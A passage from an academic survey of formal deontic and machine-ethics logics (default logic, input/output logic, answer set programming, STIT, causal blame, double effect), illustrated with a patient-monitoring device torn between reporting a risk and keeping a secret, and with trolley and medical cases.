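Without a priority, there are two extensions, one containing *t* and the other ¬*t*. If the report rule has priority, only the extension containing *t* remains. If the secrecy rule has priority instead, the device concludes *t* before the patient's request and ¬*t* after it.

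### From extensions to obligations

Horty considers two ways of deriving obligations from extensions. The first counts *p* as obligatory if at least one extension contains it. Without a priority, this makes both O(*t*) and O(¬*t*) true, but O(*t* ∧ ¬*t*) is false because each extension is consistent. The device also doesn't have to delete the patient's records, because no extension includes deleting them. Van Fraassen's scores, described earlier, are a special case in which the commands are defaults without conditions.

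Under the second reading, *p* is obligatory only if every extension contains it, so obligations cannot conflict. The device then has only the trivial obligation O(*t* ∨ ¬*t*).

Both readings also let us derive the duty to record a warning, which we can't derive in several of the weakened deontic logics. If one default is to warn the patient and another is to record any warning, both extensions contain the warning and the record.

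According to Thomason, Horty shows that the usual arguments against conflicts among all-things-considered obligations fail, and that both readings are tenable. Thomason doubts that either is enough for an agent that has to act. Some plans are better than others, so an arbitrary choice between extensions is inadequate, and the steps common to all the plans may not form a plan themselves. Both of the device's extensions include warning the patient, but the device still has to decide about the physician.

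Requiring agreement among extensions raises a further problem. Suppose the hospital wants its ethics officer notified if the device reveals a secret or conceals a risk. Both extensions then contain the notification, but each reaches it through a step that the other rejects. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, uses such conclusions to argue that a cautious reasoner should not automatically accept whatever every extension supports. This worry seems more serious for beliefs than for duties. If two witnesses contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and we may distrust both even where they agree. But the device will either reveal the secret or conceal the risk, and the officer should hear about it in both cases.

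### Norms as pairs of condition and content

Makinson and van der Torre (2003) begin *What is Input/Output Logic?* by objecting that deontic logicians usually treat norms as if they were statements, joining them with "or" or putting "not" in front of them. They argue that this makes little sense because people can obey or break a norm, but a norm is neither true nor false. Input/output logic therefore represents a norm as a pair (*a*, *x*), where *a* is the condition and *x* the content. The pair is not a formula and has no truth value.

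Given a set *G* of such norms and a set *A* of facts, the simplest version finds the obligations in three steps. It takes all the logical consequences of the facts, collects the content of every norm whose condition is among them, and then takes all the logical consequences of that content. With Cn for "the logical consequences of" and *G*(…) for the collecting step,

out(*G*, *A*) = Cn(*G*(Cn(*A*))).

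Deriving *x* from the pair (*a*, *x*) and the fact *a* is called *detachment*. Stronger versions allow reasoning by cases, or let one obligation satisfy the condition of another norm. In all of these versions, facts do not automatically become obligations. Horty's definitions, however, include the facts in every extension, so both of his readings make it "obligatory" that the patient is at risk.

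For the device, *G* contains (*r*, *t*) and (*s*, ¬*t*), and both conditions hold. The output includes *t* and ¬*t* and therefore every sentence, which is deontic explosion again. Makinson and van der Torre avoid this by applying fewer norms. They take the largest subsets of *G* whose output is consistent with the facts, which they call the *maxfamily*, and the outputs of these subsets form the *outfamily*. Here the subsets are {(*r*, *t*)} and {(*s*, ¬*t*)}, so one output requires telling and the other requires silence, as in default logic.

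In a version where facts reappear as outputs and outputs can satisfy further conditions, Makinson and van der Torre prove that Reiter's extensions are exactly the largest members of the outfamily.

The same constraint handles the duty to apologise. Let ⊤ be a condition that always holds. There are three norms: (⊤, ¬*t*), do not tell; (¬*t*, ¬*a*), if you do not tell, do not apologise; and (*t*, *a*), if you tell, apologise. Once the device has told the physician, only the first norm clashes with the facts, so the maxfamily excludes it. The second norm does not apply, and the third yields the duty to apologise. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) defends this treatment with Bengt Hansson's 1969 idea that what has happened is settled and, since "ought" implies "can", obligations must be consistent with it.

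But not every fact is settled. Makinson and van der Torre discuss a cottage whose owner keeps a dog in breach of a rule against dogs. If the owner could still give the dog away, it seems wrong to drop the rule. A message that the physician has read is settled, but the device could still cancel one waiting in a queue. The modeller has to mark this difference, because the basic formalism treats both kinds of fact as input.

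Makinson and van der Torre also worry that the results depend on how the norms are worded. Suppose a single norm forbids the device to tell the physician or the family. After the device has told the physician, the whole norm drops out, and nothing forbids telling the family. If the hospital had written two norms, one about the physician and one about the family, the second would remain. A program could split such norms automatically, but they say this "looks suspiciously like hacking". Splitting can also create additional outputs. In their example, one norm requires that there be neither a fence nor a dog, and another requires a fence and a warning sign if there is a dog. Once there is a dog, the only output requires the fence and the sign. If the first norm is split in two, there is a second output, which forbids the fence.

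### Computing the answers

A designer can list four scenarios by hand, but a hospital's policies might generate thousands. *Answer set programming* is a way to automate the search. The programmer writes rules, and a program called a solver finds the sets of statements that the rules support, the *answer sets*. The monitoring case needs two facts, *risk* and *secrecy*, and two rules:

- *tell* ← *risk*, not *silent*
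- *silent* ← *secrecy*, not *tell*

The arrow points from the conditions to the conclusion, and "not" means that the answer set does not contain the statement. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu give the general definition in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*. It amounts to a test on a guessed set. The test deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the guess contradicts, removes the remaining "not" conditions, and finds the smallest set that satisfies the rules that are left. The guess is an answer set if it matches this smallest set.

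The guess {*risk*, *secrecy*, *tell*} contains *tell*, so the second rule is deleted and the first becomes *tell* ← *risk*. The smallest set satisfying this rule and the facts is the guess itself, so it is an answer set. The guess with *silent* in place of *tell* is also an answer set, but a guess containing both fails, because both rules are deleted and nothing is left to support either statement. To give reporting priority, the programmer can add "not *exception*" to the conditions of the second rule and add the rule *exception* ← *risk*. Only the answer set with *tell* then remains.

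These rules describe what the device does. To represent what it ought to do, Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre add separate statements for "*p* is obligatory" and "*p* is forbidden". Pardo and colleagues report that both can hold at once under certain conditions. Input/output logic has also become easier to automate. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) translates it into SAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy a propositional formula, for which fast solvers exist.

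### Agents that count the penalties

Sometimes an agent can achieve an important goal only by breaking a rule. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) use answer set programming to choose between plans that break rules for this reason. They extend Gelfond and Lobo's 2008 policy language, in which strict rules have no exceptions, defeasible rules begin with "normally", and a statement prefer(*d*₁, *d*₂) switches off *d*₂ whenever the condition of *d*₁ holds. Tummala and Inclezan attach penalty points to the rules, and the solver adds up the points for every rule that a plan violates at each time step.

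Their main test is a simulated self-driving car with penalties from one to three points. In non-emergency mode, the solver first minimises penalties and then time. In emergency mode, it does the reverse. On one route, the emergency plan takes 30 time units and incurs 15 penalty points, for speeding four times and passing one "Do not enter" sign. The non-emergency plan takes 67 units and incurs none. Because time takes strict precedence in an emergency, even the smallest time saving outweighs any number of ordinary penalties.

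To protect people, Tummala and Inclezan give the rules about pedestrians and school buses a high penalty, such as 50 points, and reject every plan that incurs it. An earlier framework by Harders and Inclezan had an emergency mode that looked only for the shortest plan, and in one scenario its car drove on while pedestrians were crossing. Under the new framework, the car stops for them, but it approaches the crossing at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone because speeding incurs at most three penalty points and emergency mode prioritizes time. The experts who set the penalties would have to anticipate such behavior.

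The better plans also took longer to compute. In the traffic tests, the solver took about 4 to 19 seconds, compared with less than 2 for the earlier framework, although an optimised version reduced this to 6 seconds or less. The new framework was faster in a simpler test, where an agent had to find its way through rooms with locked doors.

In this language, the monitoring case has two answer sets if one rule normally permits telling, another normally does not, and neither rule is preferred. Tummala and Inclezan consider such ambiguity a likely flaw in the policy and leave its treatment to future work. If the rules instead state obligations, one to tell and one not to tell, they do not block each other, because in their translation the opposite of "obligatory to tell" is "not obligatory to tell". Both rules apply in a single answer set, and the device incurs a penalty whatever it does.

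The device's choice then depends on the penalties and on how the modeller divides time. Suppose silence carries a penalty of one point per time step, and breaking the confidence carries a single penalty of three. Over one time step, silence has the lower penalty, so the device keeps the secret. If the same period is divided into four steps, silence totals four points, since the device fails to report at each step. Telling at the first step totals three if the duty to report then lapses, so the device reveals the secret.

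### Where priorities come from

Lawyers have maxims for ranking rules: a specific rule overrides a general one, a later rule overrides an earlier one, and a higher authority overrides a lower one. These maxims can also conflict. Suppose the hospital has an old policy that diabetes monitors must keep confidences about diet, and a new policy that all devices must report all risks. The old policy wins by specificity and the new one by date.

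Horty's theory can represent this argument because it also lets agents establish priorities by default reasoning. A default may have a priority as its conclusion, for example "since the secrecy rule is more specific, it has priority over the report rule". A scenario must then be stable under the ordering that its own conclusions produce. If one maxim favours secrecy and another favours the report, there are again two extensions, each containing a verdict and the priority that supports it. A third default can rank the maxims, but someone may ask for a reason for that ranking too. The reasons eventually run out, and the designers, the hospital or a legislature must then decide the last priority, and the formalism at least shows which decision they made.

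Priorities can also be incomplete because nobody has decided which rule should take precedence. In that case, the two extensions accurately describe the unresolved conflict. Breaking the tie at random, or by the order in which a programmer typed the rules, introduces a priority that nobody chose.

A ranking of rules also cannot represent everything that Ross meant by weighing. Under the definition above, a stronger default defeats any number of weaker ones. Suppose secrecy ranks above each of reporting, preventing a hospital stay and sparing the patient's family worry. Secrecy then prevails even if all three favour telling the physician. Penalties can be added together, but somebody must decide how many points a broken confidence is worth.

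According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Jonathan Dancy argues that any consideration can lose its force or even count the opposite way in different circumstances. For example, the pleasure an action gives is usually a reason to do it, but not if people are taking pleasure in the suffering of others. Dancy concludes that moral reasoning does not rest on general rules. Horty replies that general rules can still guide us if they are defeasible, and he adds *exclusionary* defaults, which remove another default from consideration without supporting the opposite conclusion. If low blood sugar had confused the patient who asked for secrecy, an exclusionary default could set the request aside even if there were no risk to report.

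A default rule can be used before anyone has listed all its exceptions, but the device will also apply it in exceptional cases that nobody listed. Ignoring doubtful rules is also unsafe. If the device disregards the rule about confusion because the evidence for it is weak, the request for secrecy applies again. Thomason describes this as a paradox in which a sceptic may have to accept conclusions that a less sceptical reasoner would reject.

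The device might instead learn its rules by observing physicians. Thomason points out that it would then need to distinguish evidence against a rule from an exception to it. If a physician once keeps a dangerous secret, the report rule could be wrong, or that patient could be a special case. Thomason wrote in 2012 that he was not sure anyone had a good way to tell the two apart.

### What remains of a defeated duty

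If the report rule has priority, the only extension contains *t*, and neither of Horty's readings yields a duty of secrecy. The secrecy rule is still in the theory and still triggered, so a program could list the defaults that were triggered but defeated. This comes closer to Ross's view than standard deontic logic does, but the list by itself does not oblige the device to do anything.

The modeller can add a default that the device should apologise if it tells the physician after the patient has asked for secrecy. This gives the right result when the risk outweighs the request. The default also applies when the patient was confused and the request had no force, but there the result is doubtful. The duty to make amends seems to depend on whether the secrecy rule was defeated, as in the first case, or excluded, as in the second, so the modeller needs rules that refer to the status of other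 rules.

Tummala and Inclezan's framework checks only the rules that apply. If the policy gives the report rule priority over the secrecy rule, the secrecy rule is switched off, so telling the physician incurs no penalty and adds no entry to the solver's output. Suppose the designers instead leave out this priority and set a penalty of three points for concealing a risk and one for breaking a confidence. Over a single time step, the device still tells the physician, but the output now lists the broken confidence. To get this entry, the designers have to let an action be both obligatory and forbidden, and Tummala and Inclezan call a closely related clash, between an obligation and a missing permission, undesirable. The entry includes the rule, the points and the time step. It does not show whether the device had information about the patient's request when it sent the message, although the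 patient would probably want to know that before accepting an apology.

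## Action, knowledge and responsibility

After the device has told the physician, the patient may ask who decided to send the message, whether that agent could have done otherwise and what it knew about the request for secrecy. The formula O(¬*t*), "it ought to be that the device does not tell the physician", represents none of this. It could be true even if the hospital's network sent the message and the device could not have stopped it. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) therefore distinguishes "it ought to be the case for agent *i* that *p*" from the stronger "agent *i* ought to see to it that *p*".

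### Seeing to it that something happens

STIT ("seeing to it that") logic starts from branching time. A *moment* is a point at which agents act, and a *history* is one complete way in which events might unfold. Many histories can run through the same moment and separate afterwards. An agent's choices at a moment *partition* these histories, so every history belongs to exactly one choice. The agent picks a choice, but the other agents help determine which history within that choice comes about. Agents choose independently, so every combination of their simultaneous choices contains at least one history.

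In this example, the device can send a message or stay silent while the physician checks for messages or doesn't. The numbers are values, explained below.

| | Physician checks | Physician does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Device sends | *h*₁: 10 | *h*₂: 2 |
| Device stays silent | *h*₃: 0 | *h*₄: 0 |

An agent α sees to it that *p*, written [α]*p*, if *p* holds on every history in the choice α makes. The physician learns of the risk only on *h*₁. The device's choice also contains *h*₂, so even on *h*₁ the device has seen to it only that a message is available, not that the physician learns of the risk. On *h*₁, the device and the physician together see to it that the physician learns.

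John Horty added obligations to this picture by comparing choices the way game theorists compare strategies. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, give the definition in three steps. Each history has a numerical value. One choice *dominates* another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and the reverse is not true. A choice is *optimal* if no other choice dominates it. Then

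α ought to see to it that *p* if and only if *p* holds on every history in every optimal choice of α.

Sending dominates silence in the table, since 10 and 2 are both more than 0. The device therefore ought to see to it that a message is available. It has no obligation to see to it that the physician learns of the risk, because it can't guarantee that.

The obligation here depends largely on the values the modeller assigns. If the modeller subtracts 15 from *h*₁ and *h*₂ for the broken confidence, silence becomes the obligation. The modeller therefore has to settle the conflict between health and secrecy before assigning the values. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen treat value as primitive and, following Horty, allow it to be the total welfare of all agents, the average or a measure that also takes distribution into account.

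The device cannot have both obligations, whatever numbers are chosen, because *p* and ¬*p* cannot both hold on the histories of an optimal choice. Two agents cannot have contradictory obligations either. If the device ought to see to it that *p* and the physician ought to see to it that ¬*p*, each must be able to do so, and by independence they could both do so at once, which is impossible. Horty's account thus identifies who has a duty, but it rules out the conflict that the monitoring case is about.

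It also makes everything already settled obligatory. Once the physician has read the message, the device "ought" to see to it that the physician has read it. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* formulates stricter principles that rule this out. One requires that an obligation can be violated, and a stronger one requires that the agent itself can refrain from fulfilling it. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives an algorithm for deciding whether a formula is valid, for any number of individual agents, although adding operators for groups can make the logic undecidable.

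### Obligations of groups

Suppose the device can send an urgent alert to the physician's pager or to a web portal, and the physician can watch only one of them. The pager leads to faster treatment.

| | Physician watches pager | Physician watches portal |
|---|---|---|
| Device uses pager | 10 | 0 |
| Device uses portal | 0 | 6 |

Neither of the device's choices dominates the other, because the better one depends on what the physician does, and the same holds for the physician's choices. Neither of them therefore has an obligation to use the pager. As a group, however, they have four joint choices, and the one worth 10, in which both use the pager, dominates the rest. The group therefore ought to see to it that both use the pager.

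These are the payoffs of a game called High-Low, which *Group-Based Reasons for Action* uses because the players have no conflict of interest. Even so, if both use the portal, the result is worth only 6, although each is doing the best it can given what the other does. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* describes a proof by the philosopher Donald Regan that this problem is general. No theory that only tells agents which acts to perform can guarantee that those who follow it, however many they are, will achieve the best result open to them as a group.

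Tamminga and Hindriks (2020) argue that each member of such a group has a *member obligation* to help ensure that the group fulfils its obligation. That seems right, but the device can have this obligation and still lack information about which channel the physician is watching. In *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, Tamminga and Duijf study groups that publicly adopt a plan to coordinate their members. A hospital policy that all urgent alerts go to the pager would be such a plan.

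*An impossibility result on methodological individualism* (Duijf, Tamminga and Van De Putte, 2021) proves that a language describing only what each individual does, can do and ought to do cannot express that a group is acting permissibly. The table suggests why. If we swap the 10 and the 6, every statement about the individuals keeps its truth value, since neither has a dominant choice before or after the swap. But the group now ought to use the portal. A list of individual obligations therefore fails the test of adequacy, because it gives two different situations the same description.

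Individual and group obligations can also conflict. Dietz recounts David Copp's example of a prime minister whose child has been taken hostage. She may have a moral obligation to meet the kidnappers' demands, while her government has a moral obligation to reject them. Horty's account cannot represent this conflict if everyone's obligations come from one scale of value. If another act open to her dominated her part in the government's best plan, switching to it would leave the plan at least as good. So in at least one best plan, she does what she individually ought to do. To represent the conflict, the modeller needs a second scale on which her child counts for more.

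### What the agent knows

Horty's definition compares choices at the actual moment, even if the agent does not know which moment that is. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) discusses Horty's own puzzles about this. In one, someone hides a coin, and you may bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. You get €10 for a correct bet, nothing for a wrong bet and €5 for refraining. The best choice is always to bet on whichever side is up, so the definition implies that you ought to gamble and that you know this, although taking the €5 is sensible.

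Ramírez Abarca and Broersen call this an *objective* ought and add a *subjective* one, based on comparing choices across all the moments the agent cannot tell apart. Betting on heads is better in one moment and worse in the other, so no choice dominates and the subjective obligation to gamble disappears. If refraining also wins €10, it does at least as well as either bet in both moments, so the agent subjectively ought to refrain.

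Often an agent has some idea of what is likely. In their 2021 paper, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take an example from the film *The Verdict*. A hospital chart wrongly implies that a patient has an empty stomach. The anaesthetist relies on it, gives the anaesthetic, and the patient dies. Let a successful anaesthetic be worth 1, withholding it 0 and the patient's death −1. Objectively, she ought to have withheld it. Subjectively she had no obligation either way, because each choice was better in one of the situations she couldn't distinguish. They therefore define a third, *doxastic* ought, which is based on belief and requires the choice with the highest expected value. If she was 90 per cent sure that the stomach was empty, giving the anaesthetic had an expected value of

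0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8,

compared with 0 for withholding it. She did what she doxastically ought to have done, which is a reason to excuse her. The definition takes her probabilities as given, however, so it would also excuse an anaesthetist who was equally confident without having looked at the chart.

### The miners' puzzle

Ten miners are trapped in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. The table shows how many miners survive.

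| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the miners are in shaft A, it seems the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block B. Reasoning by cases, which some versions of input/output logic allow, then implies that the rescuers ought to block one shaft or the other. But most people think the rescuers ought to block neither. The subjective ought doesn't yield this answer, because blocking neither shaft saves nine miners while blocking the right one would save ten, so blocking neither does not dominate.

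Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, derives the answer in Deontic Action Model Logic (DAML). The model has six possible worlds, one for each combination of a shaft and a number of survivors (10, 9 or 0), and each world's value is its number of survivors. An action keeps the worlds that could result from it and removes the rest. Blocking A keeps the world where the miners are in A and all ten survive, and the world where they are in B and none survive. Since the rescuers cannot tell these two worlds apart, the expected value of blocking A is their average, 5. Blocking neither shaft keeps the two worlds with nine survivors, so its expected value is 9. An agent ought to perform an action, given a condition φ, if φ holds after the action and no alternative has a higher expected value. The rescuers therefore ought to block neither shaft. If they learn that the miners are in A,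 the worlds with the miners in B are removed, blocking A has an expected value of 10, and they ought to block A instead.

DAML treats all worlds as equally likely. Rescuers who are 95 per cent sure that the miners are in shaft A should block it, since 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 is more than 9, but a modeller would have to add duplicate worlds to get this result. Cignarale plans to add probabilities. The values are again given in advance and shared by all agents, so DAML cannot represent a patient and a physician who disagree about the worth of a secret. If two actions tie for the highest value, the agent ought to perform each of them. A device that could alert either of two equally good physicians would therefore have two obligations, though it only needs to alert one.

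One of the printed axioms also needs correcting. It makes "*i* ought to do α given ¬φ" equivalent to "α is possible, and it is not the case that *i* ought to do α given φ". Suppose the miners are in A and ten would survive if the rescuers blocked it. Blocking A is then possible but not obligatory, so the axiom makes it obligatory given a contradiction, but the semantics rules out such an obligation. The problem disappears if the right-hand side also requires α to have the highest expected value.

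Cignarale's second example is closer to the monitoring case. Alice, a hospital worker, must choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works, but never if the patient has an allergy. The second works 40 per cent of the time. Alice doesn't know whether the patient is allergic, so the first drug has an expected value of 50 for her and the second 40. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Alice knew this too, she ought to give the second drug, and Cignarale concludes that Bethany ought to inform her.

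At the point where Bethany decides, informing Alice and doing nothing have the same expected value, (0 + 40)/2 = 20, because each option averages over the two drugs that Alice might give. The values alone therefore do not support the conclusion that informing Alice is Bethany's only obligation. Cignarale reaches it by asking what Bethany ought to do given that Alice knows of the allergy and ought to act on it, and doing nothing fails this condition. If the model instead predicted that Alice would do what seems best to her, informing her would be worth 40 and doing nothing 0.

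### Norms that depend on beliefs

DAML derives obligations from values. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), the designer writes the norms down instead, and their conditions can refer to what agents believe, where B*p* means that the agent believes *p*. An autonomous car might have the rule "do not move right if you believe there is a cyclist on your right" or the stricter rule "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". If the car has no belief either way, only the stricter rule forbids moving right. A norm's condition and its content can also refer to other norms, as in "if drinking is forbidden, smoking ought to be forbidden".

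The monitoring device's rules could be O(*t* | B*r*), which requires it to tell the physician if it believes there is a risk (*r*), and F(*t* | B*s*), which forbids it to tell if it believes the patient has asked for secrecy (*s*). If the device believes both *r* and *s*, telling is both obligatory and forbidden, but nothing else follows from the conflict. Each rule has a weight, and the device chooses the action with the lowest total weight of violations. If it tells the physician, it violates the second rule, which it can do only if it believes the patient has asked for secrecy. The patient can therefore learn from the violation that the device held this belief, which the penalty points in Tummala and Inclezan's framework did not show.

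The trade-off is a restricted language, in which obligations and prohibitions may apply only to single atomic statements or to other norms, not to combinations such as "tell the physician or the nurse". This restriction blocks Alf Ross's inference about the letter, and it also prevents Horty's argument about Smith from being stated directly. A designer can partly work around this by introducing one atom for "tell somebody" and a constraint linking it to the two ways of telling. If telling somebody is obligatory and telling the physician is forbidden, the device will then choose the nurse, although the logic does not derive an obligation to tell the nurse. The language cannot express an obligation to hold or avoid a belief at all.

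In return, the part of the logic without beliefs is no harder to compute with than ordinary propositional logic. Choosing an action is harder when the agent is unsure of the facts. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, an emergency vehicle approaches a car from behind. Failing to move right has weight 1, and moving right when a cyclist is there has weight 2. The car doesn't know whether there is a cyclist, so it assumes the worst case and does not move, although moving right would be better if there were no cyclist.

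The two perspectives agree if the agent's beliefs are true and every norm is *local*, meaning roughly that the agent's own beliefs and decisions determine whether it has violated the norm. For local norms, Engesser and Ciabattoni translate the choice of action into weighted MaxSAT in polynomial time. Weighted MaxSAT is the problem of satisfying all mandatory constraints while minimising the total weight of the other constraints that fail. Existing solvers can then find the best action. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation, and they leave cases where several agents decide at once to future work.

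Making a norm local can also change what it requires. A device that never measures blood sugar forms no belief about the risk, so it does not violate the norm "tell the physician if you believe there is a risk". The designer needs a separate norm that requires the device to measure blood sugar.

### Causes and blame

STIT logic can represent whether a choice guaranteed an outcome. But in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) object that it lacks counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. They instead use *structural causal models*, which consist of variables and equations that determine each variable from others. To evaluate a counterfactual, we replace one variable's equation with a fixed value and solve the rest again.

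The obvious test for a cause, whether the outcome would have occurred without it, fails when there is a backup. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but Billy would have thrown his rock and shattered it if she hadn't. To handle such cases, the definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl lets us hold other variables at their actual values. If we keep fixed that Billy did not throw and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause.

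Responsibility for an outcome can also be a matter of degree. Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004 that an agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of other changes needed before the agent's own act would make the difference. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch first, so each has responsibility 1/6.

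This measure does not take account of what the agents expected or what an alternative would have cost them. Blameworthiness, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define it, includes both. Let *a* be the action taken, *a*′ an alternative and *c* the expected cost of each. The blameworthiness of *a* for an outcome, relative to *a*′, is

[Pr(outcome if *a*) − Pr(outcome if *a*′)] × [*N* − (*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*))] / *N*.

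Negative differences count as zero. *N* is larger than any of the costs, and a larger *N* makes cost matter less. The overall degree of blame is the highest value among the alternatives.

Suppose the device stays silent and the patient ends up in hospital. On the device's evidence, the probability of this was 0.5 if it stayed silent and 0.1 if it told the physician. Telling would have broken a confidence, at a cost of 2, and *N* is 10. The blameworthiness of silence is (0.5 − 0.1) × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.32. A second device also stays silent and its patient also ends up in hospital, but the readings were almost normal and the probabilities were 0.03 and 0.01. Its blameworthiness is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, a twentieth of the first device's, although the harm is the same.

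The result depends heavily on *N*, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave to judgement. Lowering *N* from 10 to 2.5 reduces the first device's blame from 0.32 to 0.08. The modeller also decides what counts as a cost, and here that choice makes the duty of confidence a mitigating factor in a calculation about health.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner sometimes replace the agent's own probabilities with the ones the agent should have had. They do this for cases such as a drunk driver who sincerely believes that an accident is unlikely, or a doctor who does not know of a side effect because he was too lazy to read the warning. The replacement closes the gap in the doxastic ought, provided that someone can say what the agent should have believed.

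Blame is harder to assign in groups. If every fisherman in a village justifiably expects the others to overfish, each can reason that his own restraint would change little. Each then has very little blame for the collapse of the fish stock, although together they could have prevented it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the village as one agent, with blame close to 1, and dividing this blame among its members, but they do not say how to divide it. A similar problem arises when someone is certain that another person would bring about the same harm anyway. A poisoner who is sure of this has blameworthiness 0 for the death, even if he intends it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable because such certainty is unrealistic. It still seems wrong that the poisoner's blame should shrink as he becomes more confident that someone else would kill the victim.

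Intention needs its own definition. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that outcome been fixed in advance. An agent who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one man, does not intend his death, because diverting the trolley would save the five even if he survived. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and only hitting the man stops the trolley. The agent then intends the collision but not the death if the model has separate variables for them, and intends the death if a single variable represents both.

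## Ethical principles as procedures for judging actions

To decide whether an action is permissible, an agent needs an ethical principle as well as information about causes and intentions. A programmer has to turn the principle into a test that takes a description of a situation and returns the permitted and forbidden actions. In Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2007 program for the trolley problem, the scenario rules already labelled each killing as intentional or unintentional. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, objected that the programmer had done the moral reasoning in advance and would have to repeat it for every new scenario. They wanted to describe the facts in morally neutral terms and have general rules derive the verdict.

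### Four models

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, divide the task of judging actions among four models, all written in answer set programming.

| Model | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Action model | The initial situation, the rules of change and the action performed | What happens and what is true at each time |
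| Causal model | The output of the action model | Which events result from which |
| Model of the good | A list of rights or values, with weights | How good or bad each event is |
| Model of the right | The causal links and, if the principle needs it, the value of events | Permitted or forbidden, for each principle |

The action model uses the *event calculus*, a logic of change that Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986. It represents events and *fluents*, which are properties that can change, such as "the train is on section 2". A fluent is true at time *T* + 1 if an event at *T* makes it true, or if it was true at *T* and no event at *T* ended it. Berreby and colleagues add automatic events, which occur without any action by the agent whenever their preconditions hold. They also add fluents that last only one time step, because a moving train leaves a section without anything removing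 it.

In their 2015 trolley case, a train starts on section 0 of the main track and five workers stand on section 4. One person is on a side track, and an onlooker stands on a bridge. The agent can switch the train to the side track or push the onlooker onto section 2. If the agent pushes at time 0, the train rolls forward one section per step, hits the onlooker at time 2 and stops. If the agent switches, the train hits the person on the side track at time 4.

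In the causal model, an event causes the fluents it makes true, and a fluent causes an event if it is one of the event's preconditions and the event occurs. Pushing therefore causes the collision with the onlooker through the fluent "the onlooker is on section 2". The 2015 paper also defines prevention. One event prevents a second if it removes one of the second event's preconditions, all the other preconditions are met, and the second event does not occur. Switching prevents the collision with the workers directly, while pushing prevents it only through the collision with the onlooker, a difference that matters for double effect.

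### Three principles, one trolley

*Act utilitarianism* forbids an action if another available action has better consequences overall. If each life saved counts as 1 and each death caused as −1, switching and pushing both score 5 − 1 = 4. The agent in the 2015 program has to switch or push. If we added doing nothing as an option, that option would score 0.

A *ban on killing* forbids any action that causes a killing, whatever else the action achieves.

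The *doctrine of double effect* sets four conditions for an action with a good and a bad effect:

- The action itself must be good or indifferent.
- The bad effect must not be the means to the good effect.
- The agent must intend only the good effect.
- The good effect must be at least equivalent to the bad one.

Berreby and colleagues treat pushing as morally neutral in itself, so both actions meet the condition on the act. They merge the conditions on means and intention because they hold that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. Pushing fails the merged condition because it causes one undesirable event, the collision with the onlooker, which prevents another. Switching passes because the workers would be just as safe if the side track were empty. Both actions save five lives and end one, which is proportionate.

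| | Switch | Push | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Ban on killing | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted by default |

All three principles use the same description of the trolley problem, so someone who disagrees with a verdict can trace it to the facts, the causal links, the values or the principle. But the 2017 rules for act utilitarianism add up the values of only those events that an action causes. Unless the modeller enters the five rescues as effects of switching, switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0, so act utilitarianism requires the agent to let five people die.

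### Replacing the model of the good

The main example in the 2017 paper is a doctor with three experimental treatments. With one of them, Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

| Per 100 patients | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Killed | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Score if the good is helpfulness | −5 | 5 | 20 |
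| Score if the good is respect for the right to life | 60 | 50 | 40 |

If the doctor values helpfulness, each cure counts for the treatment and each death against it, and act utilitarianism permits only Gamma. Berreby and colleagues then replace helpfulness with the right to life, keeping the medical facts and act utilitarianism the same. Under their definition, an event that involves people and does not violate a right is good in relation to that right, so patients whose condition stays the same now count in a treatment's favour. Alpha scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, and act utilitarianism permits only Alpha, the treatment with the fewest cures.

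Double effect forbids Gamma under both accounts of the good, because the deaths supply the organs. It permits only Beta if the good is helpfulness, and both Alpha and Beta if the good is the right to life. The ban on killing forbids all three treatments. Giving no treatment is not among the doctor's options, so this principle leaves the doctor with no permissible action.

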